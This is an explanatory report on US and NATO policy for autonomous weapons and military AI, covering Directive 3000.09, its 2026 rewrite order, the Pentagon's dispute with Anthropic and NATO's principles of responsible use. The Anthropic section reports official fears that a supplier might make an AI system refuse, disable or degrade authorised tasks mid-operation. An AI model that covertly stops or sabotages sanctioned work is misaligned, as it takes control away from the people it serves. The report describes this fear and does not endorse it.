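# Autonomy, human judgement and escalation control in Russian and NATO military AI policy

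## What autonomy, human control and escalation mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the usual definition covers mundane equipment that has existed for decades. A weapon doesn't need AI to qualify, as the Turkish broadcaster A News notes in a report on arms talks in Geneva. Retired US general Ross Coffman described a simple case to Jeff Schogol of the military news site Task & Purpose, in which a sensor detects movement and the weapon fires. Coffman had an AI-enabled sensor in mind, but a much cruder one would also meet the definition. AI mainly adds the ability to pick out particular kinds of object in video, which lets commanders hand over more of the fighting to weapons.

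The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and NATO have all taken positions on how much military work a machine may do. Critics fear that machines will kill the wrong people, and that fighting at machine speed will escalate a limited clash further than either government intended. Officials and experts often use the same terms to mean different things. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and describes this as a critical gap.

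### One drone, three classifications

A brigade might send a small attack drone with a camera, a warhead and a radio link over a road where enemy armour moves at night. To destroy a vehicle there, someone or something has to complete a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking the result of the strike. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* lists six steps in American usage: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense (2018) uses this sequence in its joint targeting doctrine, where it is called "dynamic targeting", and NATO (2022) adds a step, "exploit", before the assessment. "Fix" means establishing exactly where the vehicle is, and "target" covers the decision to strike it and the choice of weapon.

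The brigade could divide these steps between people and software in at least three ways.

| Step | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot spots a vehicle on the video feed | Software marks vehicles on the feed | Software searches an area that an officer drew on a map |
| Fix | Pilot works out what and where it is | Software suggests a type and position, pilot checks | Software matches the vehicle to a stored description |
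| Track | Pilot keeps the camera on it | Software | Software |
| Target | Pilot or commander decides | Pilot or commander decides | Software |
| Engage | Pilot steers to impact | Software homes in | Software homes in |
| Assess | Crew of a second drone looks | Crew of a second drone looks | Crew of a second drone looks, if there is one |

The classification depends on the fourth row. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected, even if it steers itself to them. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines the category in nearly the same way. As long as an operator chose the target, the software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, time the shot and provide terminal guidance (the homing in the last part of the flight). A weapon that waits before striking can still be semi-autonomous.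 The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until the right moment to strike a target that a person designated beforehand.

The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is smaller than the table suggests. Under the US directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. The drone is therefore semi-autonomous if the officer orders it to attack the column now crossing the bridge, but autonomous if she orders it to attack any tank of that model on the road, even though the airframe, the software and perhaps the tank it hits are the same. For its approval procedure, the Department treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous. An enemy watching the strike could not tell which order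 the officer had given, and journalists and investigators often can't either. A News observes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a given attack.

The word "select" is part of the problem. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether it means "select" or merely "detect". If marking vehicles on a screen counts as selecting them, the drone in the middle column is autonomous too. States in Geneva still disagree over whether the definition should also include "identify". Britain once used a far stricter definition than any state in that debate. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, recalls that in 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". None of the three drones could do that,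 so at the time Washington and London could have classified the same aircraft differently.

Soldiers and diplomats also describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of machine action:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a human approves that strike.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes on its own while a human watches and can stop it.
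- With a human out of the loop, the weapon strikes on its own and nobody is in a position to stop it.

The remotely operated and semi-autonomous drones have a human in the loop. The autonomous drone has a human on the loop while its radio link works and somebody watches the feed. Once the link fails, the human is out of the loop. An enemy jammer can therefore remove human supervision without anyone on the drone's own side deciding to remove it. The time available to intervene matters as much as the link. The Department of Defense calls a weapon "operator-supervised" if operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and it applies the term, among other things, to defences against missile salvoes aimed at bases and crewed vehicles. A supervisor with two seconds to react has much less control than one with two minutes, although both are on the loop.

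### Judgement and control

Human judgement is a person's assessment, at any stage from design to launch, of whether and how force should be used. Human control is a person's practical ability to limit, change or stop what a weapon does. Someone can have much of one and little of the other. Suppose the officer spends an afternoon studying traffic on the road, reads the test reports on how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, sets a boundary and a two-hour limit, and launches the drone into a valley where no radio works. She has exercised considerable judgement, but once the drone is out of contact, her only control is the boundary and time limit she set beforehand. Another operator, with a stop button and forty drones to supervise, nominally has control but hardly any time to exercise judgement.

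The difference between human judgement and human control matters because governments commit to different standards. The United States commits to what its Department of Defense calls "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows an officer to exercise that judgement before launch. Other states want to require "meaningful human control". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, take that phrase to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a human. Most governments at the 2025 Geneva talks endorsed wording that includes both control and judgement, on the grounds that they serve different functions and that legal compliance requires both.

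Those who prefer the word "judgement" have a decent argument from ordinary artillery. Nobody can recall a shell, and armies have always relied on the judgement of the gunner and his commander before firing. But the gunner knows where the shell is going, while a person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when, or where. This objection is strong against a drone that roams a district for six hours, and rather weak against one that searches two hundred metres of empty road for five minutes. A rule that limited the area and duration of the search might matter more than the choice between "judgement" and "control".

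International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules come up constantly:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not strike if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.
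- **Precaution:** attackers must do what is feasible to check their targets and to spare civilians, and that includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Image recognition can help with distinction, at least when the target is a tank and the weather is clear. Proportionality is harder to delegate to a machine, because it requires weighing a possible death in a passing car against the military value of destroying the tank at that moment. That value depends on the wider battle, which the drone's camera does not show. The officer can make this judgement before launch, but only if she can roughly foresee what will be on the road. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes these rules, raises this difficulty when it warns, as A News reports, that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit. States disagree about whether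 the law therefore requires human control and judgement. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria and Pakistan hold that it does, while the United States considers them only good ways of complying with the law.

### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or courses of action for a human to decide on. It need not be connected to a weapon. For example, a headquarters might feed satellite images and intercepted calls into such a system, receive a list of fifty buildings, approve thirty, and send crewed aircraft to bomb them. In this case a human approved every strike and no autonomous weapon was used, but the software still influenced which buildings were considered.

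Rules on autonomous weapons mostly don't cover software that supports decisions on the use of force. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, whether or not they are autonomous. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal that would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" such decisions. The phrase "materially influence" is important because it covers software that leaves the formal decision to a person.

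The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst who has an hour to clear a list of fifty buildings is in the loop for each decision but may add very little to it. The pressure grows when an armed force uses a kill web, a network in which any connected sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon, because targets then arrive faster than staff can examine them. An armed force can therefore keep its promise to have a human in the loop even if that person approves targets with little thought.

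### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. The first strike on a capital is probably escalation, but another week of the same shelling is not. Because escalation depends on how the parties see a step, one side can escalate without realizing it.

Deliberate escalation happens when a government more or less knowingly crosses such a line because it hopes to gain by it. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British war economy, and accepted the risk of angering neutral states.

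Inadvertent escalation happens when one side's deliberate act crosses a line that it did not know the other had drawn. In 1950 American-led United Nations forces drove north through Korea. China had tried to signal that it would intervene, but too subtly for Washington to understand, and its entry prolonged the war by two years. Research in Chinese records later suggested that the line was the 38th parallel. Historians had long believed that the approach to the Yalu river, much further north on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Scholars needed decades to locate the line, so a commander in the middle of a campaign can't count on finding it.

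Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. The British reply was deliberate, and crises often mix types of escalation in this way.

Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. Threats can deter a government that is considering deliberate escalation, but they do not prevent inadvertent or accidental escalation. Better information can help a government avoid inadvertently crossing a line it cannot see, while testing, training and clear procedures reduce accidents caused by faulty equipment or misread orders. If the drone's software mistakes an ambulance for a tank, a supervisor with a working link may be able to stop it. If the drone correctly attacks a radar that the enemy regards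 as part of its nuclear warning system, the supervisor sees nothing wrong and has no reason to intervene. Human control therefore offers some protection against accidents, but protection against inadvertent escalation has to come from earlier judgement by someone who knows a good deal about the enemy.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that history offers few examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a respectable argument that fears of unintended escalation are exaggerated, but it concerns how wars begin and doesn't cover escalation in wars already under way, such as China's entry into the Korean War or the bombing of London almost a year after Britain and Germany began fighting.

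### Which documents bind whom

Governments have put their commitments into texts of very different weight, and a strong phrase in a weak document may commit nobody.

A national directive is an order within one government. Directive 3000.09 binds the US Department of Defense, from the Joint Staff to the combatant commands, but no ally or adversary, and the Department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Lawfare, a national-security law site, explains that the directive does not ban any type of weapon and only sets out when a system needs an extra level of review. A memorandum of principles ranks lower than a directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said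 that the Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI is "not a department instruction". Officials on four of the ten projects said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo's tenets.

NATO's principles and policies are agreed guidance for member states, but national law and orders govern their weapons. Members state reservations when they disagree with a text, and NATO records those made to its targeting doctrine. Italy, for instance, differs on the stage at which forces must positively identify a target, and the United States has reservations about numerous terms and definitions.

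A government's submission to the United Nations sets out its negotiating position. It is evidence of what the government wants and will resist, but it creates no legal duty, even for that government. A new protocol on autonomous weapons to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, would bind the states that joined it. No such protocol exists, and in November 2026 the parties left open whether the instrument they are discussing will be legally binding.

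Military doctrine sets out how commanders should plan and fight, so it may be closer to actual practice than any of these, but some of it is not public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The latest public edition dates from 2018. Even if unpublished doctrine directs a country's own forces well, it cannot reassure an opponent who has not read it.

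## The United States: Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 changes

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls it the first major update since 2012. Both descriptions are fair, because the new version added provisions on AI and a working group to support the reviewers but did not change the central rule.

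The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) dropped the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon without changing its meaning. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, referred to action without further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition uses only "operator", which the directive's glossary defines as a person.

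The directive is mainly about "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to hit. Its stated aim is to minimise failures that could lead to them, including human error, coding errors, jamming, spoofing and decoys. The Department promises only to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed craft, hand-guided munitions or mines.

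The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders as well as operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association noted in 2023 that the revision again did not clarify the phrase.

The directive's more specific clauses require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to see the weapon's status and know how to switch its functions on and off.

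### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman |
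| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it |
| Time and area limits, risks to non-targets | The design accounts for both | Not listed again |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Testers have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
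| Monitoring | Not listed | A system is in place to notice changes in environment, data or use that could cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

None of the listed checks concerns how an adversary might interpret a strike. The officials can consider this, but a weapon that reliably hits its commander's intended targets can pass every check and still cause inadvertent escalation.

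The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

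The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at "materiel" (equipment). A gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision is exempt, but one that fires at intruders needs both reviews. Missile defence is exempt because a crew facing a large salvo has no time to approve each interception. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary acquisition and must follow the rules on testing and human judgement.

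In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The waiver removes the senior reviews and their checklist, but not the design rule, the testing requirements or each service's required legal review, because those appear in other parts of the directive. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of waivers, listed in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

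### A loitering munition goes through the process

Suppose a company offers the Army a loitering munition called the Magpie. It flies for ninety minutes and has two modes. In the first, an operator picks a vehicle from the video feed and the Magpie homes in on it. In the second, a commander draws a box on a map, and the Magpie searches the box for mobile air-defence launchers and attacks the first one it recognises, with or without a radio link.

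The second mode makes it an autonomous weapon for approval purposes. No exemption applies, because it attacks rather than defends and its warhead is lethal. The company can still build and fly prototypes before any senior official approves the design. For smaller programmes, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

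At the first review, the officials would look at the box, the ninety-minute limit, and what the Magpie does when its time runs out. They would ask how it tells a launcher from a fuel tanker, and whether the test plan includes decoys and jamming. At the second review they would have trial results, which might show that the software mistook a crane lorry for a launcher once in every two hundred sightings. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so the officials would have to decide whether that is acceptable, and they might reasonably decide differently for an empty desert than for a motorway.

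The Magpie would need both reviews again if the Army wanted it to hunt artillery lorries in a city, because the targets and environment would differ substantially from those the officials had approved. The company could avoid the senior reviews by removing the search mode. A version that intercepted drones attacking a garrison while an operator watched would also be exempt. If war broke out before the second review, the Deputy Secretary could waive that review.

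### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

Officials sometimes say that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a Defense Department official says the Department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve every strike. It describes how to get autonomous weapons approved. If a human had to approve every strike, no weapon that met its definition of an autonomous weapon could pass, and the senior reviews would have no purpose. The directive also doesn't require a human on the loop in every case. Supervision is a condition of the two defensive exemptions, but the Magpie could pass both reviews with a search mode that works out of radio contact.

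The directive requires that people can exercise judgement at some stage, and launch may be that stage. The official may have meant something like this, because the same statement also places responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command. That establishes who is responsible for a strike, but it doesn't mean that anyone approved the particular target.

### The case for and against flexible wording

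The main argument for the word "appropriate" is that weapons differ too much for a fixed rule. A destroyer under attack by a dozen missiles needs its guns to fire without waiting for approval, and a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would leave the ship exposed. Technology also changes quickly. Horowitz told NOTUS that his team drafted the current version to be adaptable, and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that a policy can be out of date within six months. The directive pairs the flexible wording with a requirement that named officials approve a weapon twice on the basis of tests.

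Critics reply that nobody can fail an undefined standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text and warned that the United States loses exclusive control over weapons once it transfers them abroad. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has been active in American drone strikes, and that there is no government-wide policy for border control or policing.

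In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declines to comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". Outsiders therefore can't learn from the Department whether it has ever rejected a weapon.

The critics seem right about the phrase. The officials who apply the word "appropriate" also decide what it means, so it rules out very little by itself. The limits on time and area rule out more, because reviewers could not honestly pass a munition at the first review if it could search for targets indefinitely and without a boundary. The practical effect of these limits depends on whether the reviewers have the time, evidence and standing to refuse, and the public record contains almost nothing about that.

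The United States has promoted a similar approach abroad. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague, and published a revised text that November. States that endorse the declaration commit to measures such as legal reviews, training, testing, oversight by senior officials and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance.

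### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required him to review the directive every year afterwards.

The memorandum gives few details of what the new version should contain. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the rest of the memorandum, which calls for faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does require AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed.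 Read literally, this would be stricter than the 2023 directive, because nobody can monitor a Magpie that has lost its radio link. The words "as needed" probably make the requirement flexible enough to avoid this result.

Reactions were wary. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggested that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the signing to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. Horowitz, who was less worried, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to care about reliability and would rather Congress wrote the human role in the use of force into law.

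News coverage up to 2 December 2026 contains no report of a new version of the directive, so the January 2023 edition is the latest publicly known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity. Trump's memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could hold some of the new policy.

Congress has meanwhile been drafting rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would put the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgement into law, with more detail on what the phrase involves. Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. A separate provision would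 forbid using AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

A Magpie searching beyond radio range is lawful under the directive if the reviewers accept it, but it might not meet the Senate text's supervision requirement, depending on how lawyers read "supervision". The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a joint bill in late November. The Senate provisions may return even if negotiators drop them this time, because they largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee in January, after the Democrats won both chambers.

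### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine gives a better idea of where some planners want to go. According to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a human initiates actions. It forecasts a shift towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

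One argument for removing human approval is that a force that waits for it will lose to an enemy whose software finds and strikes targets in seconds. This is persuasive for missile defence, where the enemy sets the pace, but the directive already exempts such defences from senior review. The argument is weaker for planned strikes, because an attacker who chooses when to open fire can usually find a few minutes for a person to check the target. Mobile launchers that appear and vanish are a harder case. Removing human approval also makes escalation harder to control, because if both armies do it to keep up with each other, neither government has much time to stop a clash it didn't want.

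The doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It says commanders should avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and that they remain responsible for what happens in their area and for compliance with the law of war. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. It came out weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Joint Staff attributed the changes to a process lasting several years.

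A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true of current practice without contradicting the doctrine, because the contested passages concern the future. But the official was describing a practice, which the Department could change without breaking any rule in the 2023 directive. It is also unclear which decisions count as "critical". Doctrine doesn't authorise a weapon, so a system of the kind the chapter imagines would still need senior reviews unless an exemption or waiver applied.

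### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the limits on autonomous weapons became an issue in the Pentagon's terms for AI suppliers. Liang reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered the Department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was already supplying the Pentagon's classified networks, objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

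When negotiations failed, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March. The designation allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in defence work. It doesn't apply to the rest of the federal government.

The government argues that commanders answer to elected leaders, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to overrule them on what is lawful. It also worries that software might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Trump wrote this position into the June memorandum, which bars companies from being able to disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but may grant waivers of up to a year.

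On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. The majority did not question the company's good intentions, but in their view the label depended on what Anthropic does and not on its reasons.

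Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its views. A federal judge in California accepted a version of this argument during the summer, in a separate case where the government had relied on a different legal rule. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials support the company. They argue that Hegseth announced his decision first and found reasons for it later, and that companies will be reluctant to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted.

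Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

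The judges did not have to decide whether AI is ready to select targets, but the dispute is relevant to the claim that American policy keeps a human in the loop. If the directive required human approval of every strike, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have ruled out anything the Pentagon's own policy allowed. The Pentagon's objection to the limit therefore suggests that the directive has no such requirement, though officials might have objected to any supplier's veto on principle.

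### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, headed by a four-star officer. The team preparing it is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers beat a larger French army. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of 30 November from its two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser. It sets these dates:

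- 4 December 2026 for guidance to the forces and orders on career fields in robotics;
- 31 December 2026 for talks with Congress about the command's powers;
- 7 January 2027 for the nomination of a commander;
- 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability.

The command does not yet exist, and accounts differ on whether creating it requires legislation. Vincent writes that a new unified combatant command must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can establish one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate's defence bill would authorise a similar command. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does nothing.

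The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", or destroying expensive enemy equipment with inexpensive drones. Many of these weapons may be remotely operated or semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Autonomous ones need that review even if they are bought through a faster process, because the directive's definition of fielding applies "regardless of the acquisition approach".

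More weapons will therefore mean more work for the same few officials, and the offices that could help them are short of staff and money. According to KJZZ, the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, while the division that helps staff apply its guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Officials on three of the ten projects surveyed by the congressional watchdog did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Liang reports that this year's budget request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds. The Army plans to field autonomous artillery and missile units by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. If the queue of reviews grows, the Pentagon can hire reviewers, speed up reviews or use the waiver more often.

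## NATO, Britain and France: principles of responsible use

NATO has no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its members buy, approve and fire their own weapons, and the alliance has mostly confined itself to principles that all of them can accept. Its 2021 AI strategy set out six, called the Principles of Responsible Use. NATO describes them as a "baseline for Allies" and says they do not supersede existing national or international obligations. Britain and France have gone into more detail. Britain regulates how its defence ministry develops and approves AI, and a French ethics committee has tried to distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

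The following example applies to all of these texts. An officer marks a three-by-two-kilometre area on a map and launches a drone that spends up to thirty minutes searching it for armoured vehicles. The drone attacks the first vehicle that matches its stored descriptions, without further human approval. If it finds nothing, it flies home. The drone is an autonomous weapon because its software selects the vehicle to attack.

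### The six principles

The principles apply to "all types of AI applications", so they cover software that only proposes targets, which the American directive leaves out. They don't cover an autonomous weapon that contains no AI, such as a gun wired to a motion sensor.

Lawfulness adds little for an officer, because national law and international humanitarian law already bind her. Explainability and traceability mostly concern designers. Software must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with procedures for verifying and validating it, which would help an investigator find out why a drone mistook a tractor for a tank. Reliability requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them throughout the system's life. If engineers tested a drone only on open steppe in summer, a commander who sends it into a snowy suburb risks a use that nobody has checked. Bias mitigation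 requires active steps against unintended bias in software and data. NATO explains this in terms of gender, ethnicity and personal attributes, which matter a great deal for software that flags people but hardly at all for software that looks for tanks.

Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, Allies will develop and use AI "with appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". The first clause resembles the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not mention the use of force, and the word "human" appears only in the second clause, which is about who answers for the result.

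Under this principle, the drone's developers must have someone accountable for choices such as the training data, and the commander must take care in setting the drone's area and time limit and in estimating the traffic on the roads. As under the American directive, nobody has to approve the specific vehicle the drone attacks.

Governability is the NATO principle closest to what most people mean by human control. An AI application must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when it shows unintended behaviour. A drone designer following this principle would build in an abort command, a way for the operator to see what the drone is doing, and a safe response to faults.

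The wording doesn't specify who or what takes these steps, or whether the ability has to last for the whole mission. If a jammer cuts the radio link in the eighth minute, a lawyer could argue that the thirty-minute limit is itself a form of disengagement, which the officer chose in advance. Another could reply that a timer doesn't respond to the drone's errors, and would let it fly for 22 more minutes whether it was circling a tank or an ambulance. The second argument seems better, but NATO's wording doesn't exclude the first.

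Deactivating a drone addresses malfunctions but does not prevent inadvertent escalation, in which the drone works as intended. The clause on unintended consequences could in theory cover that danger, but a drone's camera can't detect it.

### What NATO has added since

The alliance's autonomy implementation plan confirmed that the six principles apply to AI-enabled autonomous systems. It also committed NATO to aligning with the guiding principles that the parties to the CCW endorsed in 2019, which affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons. Much of the rest lists hoped-for outcomes. Allies should be able to deploy their systems together, manage different levels of autonomy, and hold regular exercises. They should also develop a "shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems", which suggests that they did not have one yet.

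On 10 July 2024, NATO released a revised AI strategy that kept the existing principles and added ways to put them into practice (NATO, 2024). These were assessment templates, review processes and an alliance-wide network of facilities that can test whether an application is safe and meets the principles. NATO also listed "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that merit its attention, but did not say how to resolve it.

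The revised strategy is firmer about adoption than about responsible use. Allies are to take "measurable steps" to integrate AI into their forces through commitments in NATO's defence planning process. For responsible use, the corresponding outcome is a "growing range" of standards and tools. A government could therefore miss its adoption commitments, but it is hard to see how it could fail to meet an outcome this loosely defined.

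Donmez (2026), in *NATO reaffirms alliance unity, collective defense in Ankara declaration*, reports that leaders at the Ankara summit on 8 July 2026 pledged investment in uncrewed systems, a shared "warfighting cloud" and the adoption of AI models. Secunda TV's *Declarația Summitului NATO de Ankara*, a full Romanian text of the declaration with one sum still blank, contains nothing about responsible use or human judgement. The declaration is short and also covers Ukraine and Iran, so the omission does not repeal NATO's existing principles of responsible use.

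### Who checks, and what follows from a breach

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board turns the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. According to its founding text, published in October 2022 (NATO, 2022), the board produces toolkits and is to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard will cover processes rather than particular weapons. Two years later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) still described it as under development.

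People who run AI projects within NATO's own organisation periodically assess themselves against the principles, and they will have to comply with the standard once the board issues it. National governments can choose whether to use the board's tools. The board must also ensure that its work does not raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". That instruction is reasonable for a body that wants armies to use its tools, but it would be unusual for one responsible for inspecting them.

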